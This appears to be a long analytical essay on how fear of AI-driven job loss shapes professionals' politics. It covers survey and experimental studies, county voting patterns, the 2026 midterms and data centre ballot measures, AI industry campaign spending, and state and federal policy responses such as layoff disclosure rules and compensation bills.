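Office workers now worry about automation at least as much as manual workers do. In *What is Work For?* (2026), a survey of workers in several countries, 40 percent of white-collar workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29 percent of manual and service workers. The worry began before ChatGPT. *Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated* (Knotz 2025) uses an OECD survey of 27 countries from October and November 2022, in which about a third of people both with and without a degree thought that a robot, software, an algorithm or AI was likely to replace them within five years.

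American workers fear far more job losses to AI than have been recorded. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) report in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* that, at the end of 2025, workers put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20 percent on average. In a workforce of about 160 million, that would mean 32 million lost jobs. The announced job cuts that US employers attribute to AI would total roughly 310,000 over two years at the 2026 rate. Announcements miss many losses, but they would have to miss 99 percent for the two numbers to match. Voters may therefore react to AI well before it displaces many of them.

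Well-paid workers are also more hopeful about AI. In an August 2026 poll by Ipsos and the liberal group Groundwork Collaborative, four in ten workers earning $100,000 or more expected AI to make their jobs better, compared with 19 percent of those earning less than $50,000, according to Semafor. In a survey of about 2,500 working-class voters for the progressive group Working Families Power, 73 percent were worried that AI would lead to job losses in the United States, according to Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act*. The two polls suggest that many professionals see something to gain from AI, but they don't show that professionals feel safer than other workers, because worrying about job losses across the country isn't the same as fearing for one's own job.

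An exposure score gives everyone in an occupation the same number, so it can't separate hopeful professionals from fearful ones. Hartley and colleagues found that people who spend more hours using AI are more afraid of losing their jobs to it, even within the same group of occupations. In *What is Work For?*, people in Denmark and India who actively used AI at work were more likely to expect it to automate their own jobs, but less worried about its effect on society. The pattern was reversed in the other countries. People who work mainly for status were especially worried about their own jobs, while those who work mainly for money were the most anxious about AI overall.

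### Why felt risk and exposure point to different parties

Studies of how professionals vote reach nearly opposite conclusions depending on whether they measure how at risk professionals feel or how exposed their jobs are to technology. Knotz found that graduates who thought technology was likely to replace them were about 3 percentage points more likely than other graduates to support populist or radical right-wing parties. The analysis compared people in the same country and industry and controlled for income, age and other differences. Graduates who felt replaceable were also about 2 points less likely to support left parties, but that difference was statistically significant only in versions of the analysis with fewer controls. Among people without degrees, feeling replaceable made no significant difference to support for either group of parties.

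Knotz had to judge how to classify some parties, counting the US Republicans as populist right and the British Conservatives as mainstream right, but the results hardly changed when he classified them differently or left either country out. A greater weakness is that each respondent answered only once. People already drawn to the populist right may be more likely to feel that the economy is leaving them behind, in which case their politics would explain the fear. The effect is also small. If a third of graduates feel replaceable and this makes them 3 points more likely to support the populist right, those parties gain about one point among graduates overall.

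In Western Europe, by contrast, Lall (2026) found in *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* that people in occupations more exposed to AI were less likely to support redistribution, left parties or the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. Lall argues that exposed workers tend to expect AI to make them more productive and better paid. If they think the gain in income outweighs the added risk of losing work, they have less reason to pay for a bigger safety net.

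Both results can be true of the same voters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people in exposed occupations who feel safe are 5 points less likely to support the populist right than people in other occupations. Suppose also that 30 percent of exposed workers feel replaceable, and that this makes them 3 points more likely to support it than their colleagues. The difference for the exposed group as a whole is then:

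0.7 × (−5) + 0.3 × (−5 + 3) = −4.1 points

Asking people about their fears would show that those who feel threatened lean towards the populist right, while looking only at occupations would show that exposed workers lean away from it. If this explanation is right, the politics of exposed professions depends largely on how many of their members expect to lose out.

That share could have changed since these studies began. Knotz's survey ended just before ChatGPT came out. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, the first version of Lall's paper, reported the same pattern in August 2025, several months before AI agents came into wide use at work. Lall's argument depends on people believing that AI helps them do their jobs. If agents lead more professionals to believe that AI can do those jobs without them, support for redistribution should rise.

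It is less clear that the left would benefit. Knotz found that graduates who felt replaceable moved towards the populist right, even though they also wanted more generous compensation, which by itself should have drawn them away from it and towards left parties. Knotz suspects that threats make people more authoritarian, but the survey had no questions that could test this. Whatever the reason, promises of higher unemployment benefits may not be enough to win these voters.

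### Compensation, training or limits on AI

People who feel at risk from technology generally prefer compensation, such as unemployment benefits, to training. Knotz reports that Busemeyer and colleagues found this in an earlier round of the OECD survey, even among graduates, who normally favour spending on education. They argue that people prefer benefits because benefits help immediately, while training may never lead to a job.

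Experiments can test whether the fear itself changes what people want, which surveys like these can't, but their results are weaker and less consistent. In Spain, Gallego and colleagues found that informing people about the risks of new technology increased support for slowing technological change but not for compensation, according to a review in Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), *Rage Against the Machine?*. The review also covers experiments by Zhang, in which information about automation changed what people believed about the risks but not which policies they supported.

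Anelli, Colantone, Gallego and Stanig showed workers videos of a language model performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation, because a written paragraph about automation may be too abstract to change anyone's mind. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* that the videos raised support for restricting technology, through measures such as an automation tax or AI regulation, but had no effect on support for ordinary redistribution.

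Haslberger and colleagues had people use AI themselves. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 working-age British adults with ChatGPT accounts, most of whom rarely used them. Everyone did three office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answering questions about a complicated document. A randomly chosen half did the tasks with ChatGPT and the other half without it. The researchers then asked participants about job security, AI and the role of government.

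Using ChatGPT did not make participants more afraid of losing their jobs. They became 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or want the government to limit it. But they also supported government training more and placed themselves further to the left. Support for unemployment benefits and guaranteed jobs rose too, though these increases were only marginally significant.

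| What people experienced | Compensation | Training | Limits on technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt at risk (Busemeyer and colleagues) | More support, including for robot taxes | Less support | – |
| Received information about technological risk (Gallego and colleagues) | No increase | – | More support |
| Watched AI do their main task (Anelli and colleagues) | No change | – | More support |
| Used ChatGPT for office tasks (Haslberger and colleagues) | Slightly more support | More support | Less support |

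Haslberger and colleagues think the participants were worried about other people. Someone who finds AI useful may expect to keep up with it and still see that less skilled workers could suffer. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not preregister it, and they had predicted that using AI would make people fear for their own jobs. The move to the left may also partly reflect the order of the questions, since participants placed themselves on the political scale just after answering questions about social policy and may have wanted to be consistent.

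Graduates changed their minds less than other participants, and their support rose significantly only for training. Among participants who worked without ChatGPT, non-graduates were less supportive of government help than graduates and further to the right. Among those who used it, graduates and non-graduates held much the same views. Of the non-graduates, 14 percent of those who used ChatGPT thought they were likely to lose their jobs to someone better with technology, compared with 6 percent of those who didn't use it. The sample is small, so these differences are uncertain.

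The videos and the British tasks may have had opposite effects on support for limits on AI because they presented it differently. The videos show AI doing a worker's job alone, whereas a participant who asks ChatGPT to improve an email is still in charge and gets the credit for the result. The chatbots of 2023 were mostly used as in the email task, while an agent that completes a whole project is more like the AI in the videos. As agents spread, more professionals may come to favour limits on AI, though these experiments did not test that directly.

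For now, governments can respond to these demands by offering training, which is politically easier than restricting AI companies and appeals to professionals who expect to keep their jobs. But people who feel at risk want training less than any other kind of help.

### From wanting action to signing a petition

People are much more likely to want the government to act on automation and AI than to do anything about it themselves. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Among those who had not read any political message, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. About 43 percent of all respondents said they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org, but only about 3 percent did.

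Part of this drop comes from the survey's design, because the polling company didn't allow a link to the petitions next to the question and respondents had to wait until the end to sign. But signing took only a few clicks, far less effort than organising a campaign. The signers also wanted different things. Just over half chose a petition to promote AI while protecting workers from it, 36 percent chose one that called only for protection, and 12 percent chose one that called only for promotion.

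Battiston and colleagues also tested whether politicians could mobilise people. Before answering these questions, about 70 percent of respondents read a randomly assigned statement by a fictional politician. Some read that AI would create jobs and that the government should promote it, others that it would destroy jobs and that the government should protect workers, and others a mixture of the two.

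The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted intervention by 6.7 percentage points, but it did not make people more willing to sign a petition. The optimistic and mixed statements made them about 3 points less willing. A politician who warns about AI may therefore convince more voters that the government should act without making them more likely to press for it. By the time the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again, about two months later, those who had read a statement wanted the same policies as those who hadn't.

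One reason may be that the statements didn't feel personal. They didn't make people more likely to expect to lose their own jobs, whereas the videos in the experiment by Anelli and colleagues showed each worker a machine doing that worker's own task. The timing also matters, because few respondents in late 2024 could have seen an AI agent complete a long project, so a warning about mass job loss was easier to dismiss than it would be in late 2026.

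Across the whole sample of the general public, the statements drew people towards the mixed petition. But among people in occupations highly exposed to AI, the statements increased the division between those who wanted to promote AI and those who wanted protection from it. Exposed professionals may therefore become more divided over AI if politicians begin to argue about it.

Party leaders in the three countries rarely mentioned AI in their Facebook posts, and the main parties' most recent election programmes gave it little attention. Battiston and colleagues suggest that parties are waiting because they can't yet tell who will win and lose from AI, and because warnings about it do not mobilise voters. They cite Borwein and colleagues, who found that voters do not reward candidates who promise to protect workers from automation and AI the way they reward those who promise protection from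 offshoring. A politician seeking the votes of worried office workers may therefore do better by campaigning against foreign competitors than against AI, even if AI is the greater threat to their jobs.

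## How exposed places vote

US counties where many people work in jobs exposed to AI tend to vote Democratic. Election results don't yet show whether losing work to AI changes how anyone votes. AI became a campaign issue in the 2026 midterm elections mainly because of the data centres that run it, not because of jobs.

### What happened with industrial robots

Frey, Berger and Chen found that Donald Trump did better in 2016 in parts of the United States where industry had adopted more robots. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig found that exposure to robots increased support for nationalist and radical-right parties in Western Europe. Both studies used versions of the shift-share design, so they can't show whether the displaced workers themselves changed their votes.

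These workers may not have blamed robots, either. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Nicole Wu in which workers blamed their insecurity on trade and immigration rather than automation.

### Counties with more AI jobs

Antoniades and colleagues expected AI to have a different effect on elections because the firms that first adopted it were hiring. Using millions of job advertisements, they measured how much demand for AI skills grew in 2,715 US counties between the presidential elections of 2020 and 2024:

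growth in AI demand = sum over occupations of (change in the share of local job ads that ask for AI skills × occupation's share of county jobs in about 2009)

Suppose 5 percent of a county's workers are in finance, and the share of local finance job ads that ask for AI skills rises from 1 to 3 percent. Finance then adds 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 percentage points to the county's score. That is about one standard deviation, so most counties differ only slightly in their job advertising.

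An increase of one standard deviation raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote by 3.4 percentage points. It also made the Democrats 6.4 points more likely to win over a county. The effect on their vote share was about 5 points in Republican strongholds and 2 points in Democratic ones.

Antoniades and colleagues offer two explanations. They argue that in Republican areas, moderate voters rewarded the Democrats, who then held the presidency, for a good local job market. Survey data support this. Where AI demand had grown more, moderates and independents were less likely to be unemployed, had a better opinion of the economy and approved more of President Biden. In Democratic areas, AI jobs seem to have attracted graduates, who tend to vote Democratic.

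The study does not show how displaced professionals vote, because job ads record where employers want more people. If an insurer hires 20 AI engineers in Seattle and uses their software to close a claims office in Ohio, Seattle's score rises and the claims staff don't appear in the data at all. Antoniades and colleagues describe their measure as the part of labour-market "tightness" (job openings per job seeker) that comes from AI. But the number of job seekers cancels out:

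(AI openings ÷ job seekers) ÷ (all openings ÷ job seekers) = AI openings ÷ all openings

The measure could even show a fall in hiring as a rise in AI demand. Suppose 1 percent of a county's job ads ask for AI skills, and employers in every occupation then cut their other ads by a tenth. The AI share rises to 1.1 percent, an increase of about one standard deviation, with no increase in AI ads. The survey answers suggest that most high-scoring counties were doing well in 2024, but the measure could mislead in a year when junior hiring is falling.

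It is also uncertain whether AI caused the change in votes. Antoniades and colleagues measured the change in AI jobs from each county's own job ads, whereas the usual shift-share design uses changes from outside the county. A growing university town might therefore gain both AI jobs and Democratic voters for reasons unrelated to AI. They controlled for education, population, Chinese imports, robots and Covid-19, among other things.

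In a placebo test on the 2016 and 2020 elections, held before ChatGPT existed, AI demand had no significant effect on the Democratic vote share. But it did make the Democrats 2.7 points more likely to win over a county, which suggests that some of these places were already moving towards them.

The size of the effect is uncertain too. A gain of 3.4 points in vote share normally adds nearly 7 points to a candidate's lead, but the estimated increase in the Democrats' margin of victory was only about half a point.

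Even if the result is correct, it may not last. If voters reward the president's party for a local boom, they would have helped Republicans once Trump returned to office, though an influx of graduates would still help Democrats. Most of the measured decline in young workers' employment in exposed occupations also came after the 2024 election.

### Where exposed professionals live

A map from the Brookings Institution, a think tank, comes closer to locating the people who might lose work. In *The political geography of AI exposure*, Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026) scored occupations by how people use Claude, giving tasks that people hand over to Claude twice the weight of tasks they do with its help. Each county's score depends on its mix of occupations.

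Of the 100 most exposed counties, 62 voted Democratic in 2024, and those 62 contain three-quarters of the group's population. They include Manhattan, San Francisco and the counties around Seattle and Minneapolis. Among the swing states, Arizona and Georgia are in the 15 most exposed states, while Nevada ranks last nationally. But the differences between states are modest, with scores running from about 10 percent in states such as Mississippi to 17 percent at the top.

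The map assumes that a marketing job in Boulder is as exposed as one in rural Mississippi, and use of one company's model may not match use of AI in general. Muro and colleagues also say that the correlation isn't causal. Big cities have many office jobs and many graduates, and they would probably vote Democratic without AI.

A county's vote doesn't show how its exposed workers voted. Suppose 15 percent of a county's voters have exposed jobs and the Democrats win 60 percent of the vote. All the exposed workers could have voted Republican if about 71 percent of everyone else voted Democratic. Inferring individual behaviour from group averages is called the ecological fallacy. The fallacy could matter here because Lall's study of individuals in Western Europe found that people in exposed occupations leaned towards the mainstream right.

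The American AI Jobs Risk Index from Tufts University covers 784 occupations and estimates that 9.3 million US jobs are vulnerable to AI, with a potential loss of $200 billion in income. Angelo reports that Bhaskar Chakravorti, who led the study, expects the "Wired Belt" of white-collar suburbs around cities such as Philadelphia, Atlanta, Phoenix and Detroit to become a major political force. Chakravorti argues that the professionals there know how to write, organise and reach their representatives in Congress.

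The index estimates where jobs are at risk but contains no evidence about how people will vote. Chakravorti puts one-sixth of the vulnerable jobs in swing states. The seven swing states of 2024 have about 18 percent of the US population, so this is roughly the share one would expect if the risk were spread evenly. His argument therefore depends more on how close elections in those states are than on an unusual concentration of threatened professionals.

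### How many votes would have to change

Small groups can decide close elections. Suppose 4 million people vote in a state and the winner leads by 1 percentage point, or 40,000 votes. If 20,001 people switched from the winner to the loser, the result would reverse, because each switch narrows the gap by two votes. Reversing it with people who normally stay at home would take 40,001 of them, because each adds only one vote.

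Suppose the state has 100,000 displaced professionals who vote, of whom 60,000 already supported the losing party. Only the other 40,000 can switch to it, and just over half of them, 20,001, would have to do so to change the result. Knotz found that graduates who felt replaceable were only about 3 percentage points more likely than other graduates to support the populist right. If losing a job moved votes by that much, 20,001 switchers would require about 670,000 displaced professionals.

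Location matters in two ways:

- **Safe districts.** In a race for governor, votes count equally wherever people live in the state. But suppose the state also has ten congressional districts with 400,000 voters each. In a district with a 1-point gap, 2,001 switchers change the result. In one with a 30-point gap it takes 60,001, which is more than all the displaced professionals in the state who could switch.
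- **Moving away.** If a quarter of the displaced professionals leave the state, the losing party loses 15,000 votes and the winner 10,000. The winner's lead grows to 45,000. The losing party now needs 22,501 switchers from the 30,000 who remain, or 75 percent instead of 50.

Professionals who move from San Francisco to Phoenix would gain electoral weight, because they would be leaving a safe state for a contested one. The people most able to move may therefore gain or lose electoral weight depending on where the remaining jobs are.

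The margins in this example are realistic. Trump won Wisconsin in 2024 by about 29,000 votes, so fewer than 15,000 voters switching sides could have changed the result. But they would have to switch in the same direction, which is the harder condition to meet because exposed professionals do not yet agree on what they want.

### What voters decided in November 2026

The midterm elections on November 3, 2026, were the first test of AI as an issue in a national campaign. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, 2026). The clearest votes on AI were local. Voters in ten states decided 41 ballot measures on data centres, including 21 in Ohio and seven in Illinois (Trapnell, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 2026). Opponents of data centres won 40 of them.

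Voters in 41 communities approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have supported them, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review requirement for industrial projects. These communities are not a random sample, because communities tend to hold such votes after a project has met opposition. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that large majorities of voters nationally also opposed having a data centre built in their community.

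People voted against data centres mainly for reasons other than jobs. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists concerns about electricity costs, land use and local control. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* describes a Washington Post analysis of candidates' online posts, which found that candidates had turned against data centres since 2024 partly because the buildings bring few jobs. Their complaints about jobs were mostly of this kind, rather than about AI replacing professionals such as accountants. The votes were also not mainly in the suburbs of Chakravorti's Wired Belt. The Ohio communities that restricted or banned data centres included small towns such as Conneaut, Defiance and Upper Sandusky.

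Poll results seem to conflict on how much AI mattered. More than half of voters told CBS News' exit pollsters that data centres were a major factor in their vote. But when the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan asked voters after the election what had driven their vote, AI came last, at 1 percent. In an October NBC News poll, 3 percent considered AI data centres the country's most important issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

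The results differ mostly because the questions differ. A voter can call data centres, grocery prices, immigration and health care all major factors, but can choose only one top issue. In Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 4 percent chose AI as their first or second issue, compared with 46 percent for the cost of living and 23 percent for jobs and the economy. On election day about four in ten voters named the economy as the top issue, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

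Some voters who named jobs or the economy may have been thinking of AI, but there is no way to identify them from these figures. Fear of losing work did come up in the campaign. In a discussion that Mills reported, Andrew Mamo, a Democratic communications adviser, said young union members in Michigan were worried about what AI would do to the careers they were just starting, stressing that many were working-class. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, heard similar fears from students there, including skilled programmers. These are anecdotes, but they fit the employment data, in which young people without degrees have lost the most work.

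### What the race results show

Democrats who took hard-line positions against data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all previously Republican, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". In Texas, Gina Hinojosa, the Democratic candidate for governor, demanded a moratorium, and James Talarico, who won the Senate race, wanted to end a tax exemption for data centres. Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026) puts the projected cost of that exemption at almost $3.3 billion.

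It is hard to tell how much opposing data centres helped Democrats. Republicans were unpopular for many other reasons, and Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason attributes this to candidates of both parties having turned against data centres, so that attacking them no longer set a Democrat apart. Democrats in difficult races may also have been more willing to try a new issue, in which case they would have done worse whatever they advertised.

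Party loyalty also limited the effect. CBS News found that most Republican voters opposed having a data centre in their area, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Exposed professionals who dislike AI could also stay loyal to their party, in which case a rival party would gain little by agreeing with them about AI.

### What the AI industry's money bought

AI companies and investors organised easily, as Olson expected of groups with concentrated interests. They worked mainly through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic backs a rival network, Public First, which wants stronger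 safeguards.

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats (Stan, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). Much of it went to the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City, where the two AI super PAC networks spent $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act on AI safety (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

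The industry became more cautious after that. By late October, only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and Sledge reports that campaign finance observers saw this as a response to public hostility. The largest spending on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million, from groups linked to Leading the Future, on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races also lost.

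These defeats don't prove that the money was useless, because it was a bad year for Republicans and safe seats would not have changed hands anyway. A donor to a safe incumbent may want access to a future committee chair rather than influence over the result. The two networks fought over how strictly to regulate AI and did not address what the government should do for people who lose work to it. Displaced professionals had no comparable organisation.

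### Why a building site mobilises people

People in dozens of towns have organised against data centres, while the loss of entry-level jobs across the country has mostly made people anxious. This difference fits Olson's and Hirschman's arguments.

People who live near a data centre site know who else is affected, and a planning hearing gives them a date and a place to meet. Graduates who were never hired have no such way to find each other. Some communities also had organisers before the first proposal arrived. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that Black environmental organisers had been fighting these projects for years.

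The local government can also refuse a data centre. In a town where 5,000 people vote, 2,501 can impose a ban, and a few dozen volunteers can talk to most of the voters. Each volunteer has a reasonable chance of affecting the outcome, so they are less tempted to leave the work to others. A town can't vote on whether a bank in New York should use AI to write its reports, and banning a data centre doesn't protect office jobs, since the software can run just as well in another state.

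A homeowner also has a harder time escaping a loss than a displaced analyst does. If a noisy industrial site lowers the value of her house, she can't avoid the loss by selling, so fighting the project is often her best option. The analyst can look for another job, which leaves her less time to organise.

Few local people have a reason to defend a data centre once the construction work ends. In focus groups, Buchanan heard voters describe data centres as places where "nobody actually works". AI in an office has local defenders, including the experienced staff it helps. A politician who opposes AI at work may therefore offend many of the professionals they hope to win over, whereas opposing a data centre offends a distant company and perhaps some builders.

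A mass layoff at a single office would be the closest equivalent to a data centre's building site. But the workers would be trying to reverse a decision their employer had already made, whereas opponents of a data centre can often stop it before construction begins.

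## What policy they have obtained

By December 2026, New York, Connecticut and California had each adopted a rule requiring employers to disclose when AI contributes to a mass layoff. Workers threatened by AI had obtained little else from American legislators. Several bills in Congress would pay displaced workers or limit AI, but none of the main ones had passed.

These measures differ in how much they help workers. Requiring employers to disclose AI's role in layoffs gives governments and economists information, but it doesn't restore anyone's job. Compensation replaces some of the lost income, and restraint can prevent the job loss.

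A measure that professionals asked for and got is evidence of their political leverage. The evidence is weaker if unions that mostly represent other workers won the measure, or if politicians acted on their own initiative.

### How film workers responded to offshoring

When producers moved American film work abroad, groups in low-skilled occupations were the most likely to seek the government's help. They gave the most support to countervailing duties, which are tariffs that offset a foreign government's subsidies, and to action under Section 301 of US trade law, which lets the government retaliate against unfair foreign practices. Offshoring can widen the pay gap between low-skilled and high-skilled workers, so low-skilled workers had more reason to object.

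Both groups worked in film, but they did not have the same interest in protecting it. Owen and Johnston's surveys showed a similar division between routine workers and professionals. Film is an imperfect precedent, because much of the work needs a crew on set and can't be done remotely. But if the same pattern holds for AI, clerks and customer service staff will ask for protection before analysts and lawyers do.

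### State disclosure rules

| Measure | Who pressed for it | Latest status | What employers must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's layoff-notice question | The state labour department | In force since 2025 | Whether a mass layoff is related to AI |
| Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 | Democratic legislators, with support from unions | Layoff question in force since October 2026 | Whether a mass layoff is related to AI or other new technology |
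| California's SB 951 | The state's union federation | Signed in September 2026, takes effect in July 2027 | Whether AI is responsible for a mass layoff |
| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Two Democratic legislators and several unions | Passed in June 2026, unsigned in early September | Jobs lost, created and left unfilled because of AI, every year |

The first three measures add a question to WARN notices, the advance warnings of mass layoffs that larger employers must file. Federal law requires employers with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of certain closings and layoffs, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins.

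New York's experience suggests that asking employers about AI on layoff notices reveals very little. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, reported that no employer had filed a notice citing AI in the year after the state added the question. Yet New York has about 6 percent of the US population, so if the job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first 11 months of 2026 had been spread evenly by population, more than 8,000 of them would have been there.

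Some of the missing cuts may be too small to require a notice, or may be plans that employers will carry out over several years. Employers also have more reason to cite AI in an announcement, where it may please investors, than on a state form, where it gains them nothing and may attract unwelcome attention. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, said "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" until there is clear guidance on what counts as an AI-related layoff and whether employers have to answer.

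Better answers on WARN notices would still miss most of the lost work, because the notices cover layoffs and most of the measured decline among young workers has come from reduced hiring. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reported that Liya Palagashvili, a labour economist at the Mercatus Center, made this point to a Senate subcommittee in July 2026. She suggested adding workers' occupations to the wage records that employers already file, which would show which jobs are growing or shrinking without asking anyone to name the cause.

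Connecticut's layoff question is a small part of a law mainly about other subjects, including companion chatbots, whistleblowers at AI companies and automated hiring. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026) describes the question as a way to gather information for policymaking. The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 4 over the objections of the business association CBIA, whose *Senate Passes Sweeping AI Mandates* (2026) warned of costly new obligations. Governor Ned Lamont signed it on May 27, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50 (2026).

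Unions supported the Connecticut bill but wanted more than they got. SEIU 32BJ, which mainly represents building workers such as cleaners and security guards, wanted the bill to let workers sue if AI decisions harmed them. A local branch of the Communications Workers of America wanted it to require employers to bargain over AI. Lawmakers added some union-related provisions and then removed them, according to *Connecticut AI Bill Would Put Workplace Technology on the Bargaining Table*, in which the Yankee Institute, a free-market think tank, criticises the unions' demands.

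A few professionals also spoke in favor of the bill. Anna Mae Duane, who directs the University of Connecticut's humanities institute, had hosted a panel on whether AI would replace members of the university's union, a question the union had raised. The provost of Charter Oak State College argued for an AI training academy, which his college was well placed to help run, citing an estimate that AI would affect 145,000 "cognitive-heavy" jobs in the state within three years.

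Connecticut's SB 5 called for a research hub to track AI's effects on the state's workforce. Labour commissioner Danté Bartolomeo told legislators that her department could not set up the hub with its existing funds (Bartolomeo (2026), in *March 4, 2026 General Law Committee, SB 5*). She estimated that the hub would need one economist and one research analyst.

California offers better evidence of union influence. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 951, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it together with three other bills on AI at work. The law requires notice to workers and orders the state to publish a quarterly summary of job losses caused by technology and to study AI's effect on hiring. The study could reveal more than the notices because it doesn't depend on employers dismissing anyone.

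### New York's unsigned act

The AI Labor Information Act would measure displacement better than any of the layoff notices. It would require publicly traded corporations and businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on their use of AI. The New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) lists what they would have to count, including workers displaced, hours cut, jobs created, and positions eliminated by not refilling them.

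Suppose an insurer's claims department shrinks from 80 people to 60 because 20 leave during the year and AI takes over their work. The insurer has dismissed nobody, so it files no WARN notice, but under the act it would report 20 unfilled positions. The act would still miss some displacement. If a growing firm buys AI instead of creating ten junior jobs, it has no old positions to leave unfilled.

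Both houses of the legislature passed the act in June 2026, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). Leaders from the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, joined the Communications Workers and the Teamsters in urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it. On September 4, lawmakers were still pressing her to act on it (*New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation*, 2026). Giella's account of state disclosure rules, published on December 3, mentions New York's layoff question but not the act.

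In November, Hochul vetoed a different AI bill, which would have made chatbots warn users about errors, although the legislature had passed it almost unanimously. Trade groups representing companies such as OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against it (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). Hochul said the bill was too broad and might violate free-speech protections.

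### What Congress has considered

GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a brief by Mittal and Manning, reviews six bills on AI and jobs that members of Congress introduced between March 2025 and March 2026. The bills mainly aim to collect better data and support training. Mittal and Manning doubt that anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI or identify the workers it will displace. They also question whether training programmes could grow fast enough if AI displaced people faster than earlier technologies did.

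The table shows how party support narrows as the bills become more ambitious.

| Bill | Leading sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Mark Warner (Democrat), Josh Hawley (Republican) | Make companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Jim Banks (Republican), John Hickenlooper (Democrat) | Improve surveys and forecasts, and require disclosure of AI's role in mass layoffs |
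| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | Ron Wyden (Democrat) | Extend unemployment benefits and pay displaced workers while they retrain |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act | Mark Kelly (Democrat) | Tax the industry to pay for training, jobs and benefits |
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | Greg Casar (Democrat) | Tax AI companies to pay for public jobs |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence |

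Republicans have joined only the first two, which involve little spending and no restrictions. Warner has also proposed a data bill with the Republican Ted Budd, according to FedScoop, and Kelly has proposed another with Banks and the Republican Todd Young. Battiston and colleagues suggested that parties are waiting to learn who will gain and who will lose from AI. Until then, a data bill lets politicians show concern without siding with either group.

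Such bills could still help displaced workers later, since a benefit for people displaced by AI requires some way to identify them. But if Hawley is right that AI could push unemployment to 10 or 20 percent within five years, a public report on layoffs is a very small response.

### Plans to compensate displaced workers

Wyden introduced his bill in October 2026 with three Democratic co-sponsors, including Chuck Schumer, the party's leader in the Senate. Unemployment benefits usually last up to 26 weeks. Under the bill, they could last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*).

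That threshold is far above current unemployment. The national rate was 4.1 percent in June. The labour force, which includes the unemployed, is about 170 million people, so raising the rate to 8.5 percent would take roughly 7.5 million more unemployed people:

(8.5% − 4.1%) × 170 million ≈ 7.5 million

This is more than thirty times the number of job cuts that employers have attributed to AI since 2023. AI could therefore ruin job prospects in several professions without triggering the longer benefits.

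Another part of the bill, a programme called Transition Wages, addresses AI more directly. It would give people displaced by technological change up to 26 additional weeks of support while they retrain. The bill would also create a jobseeker's allowance for people outside the ordinary unemployment insurance system, such as gig workers, whatever the cause of their unemployment. Ordinary unemployment insurance requires a work history, so the allowance could matter a great deal to graduates who never got a first job, if its rules cover them.

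Transition Wages would face the same problem as the layoff notices, because someone has to decide whether technology caused the job loss. If that decision relied on employers' reports, workers in New York would have had almost no chance of qualifying so far. A benefit paid regardless of cause would avoid this problem but cost more, because it would cover more people.

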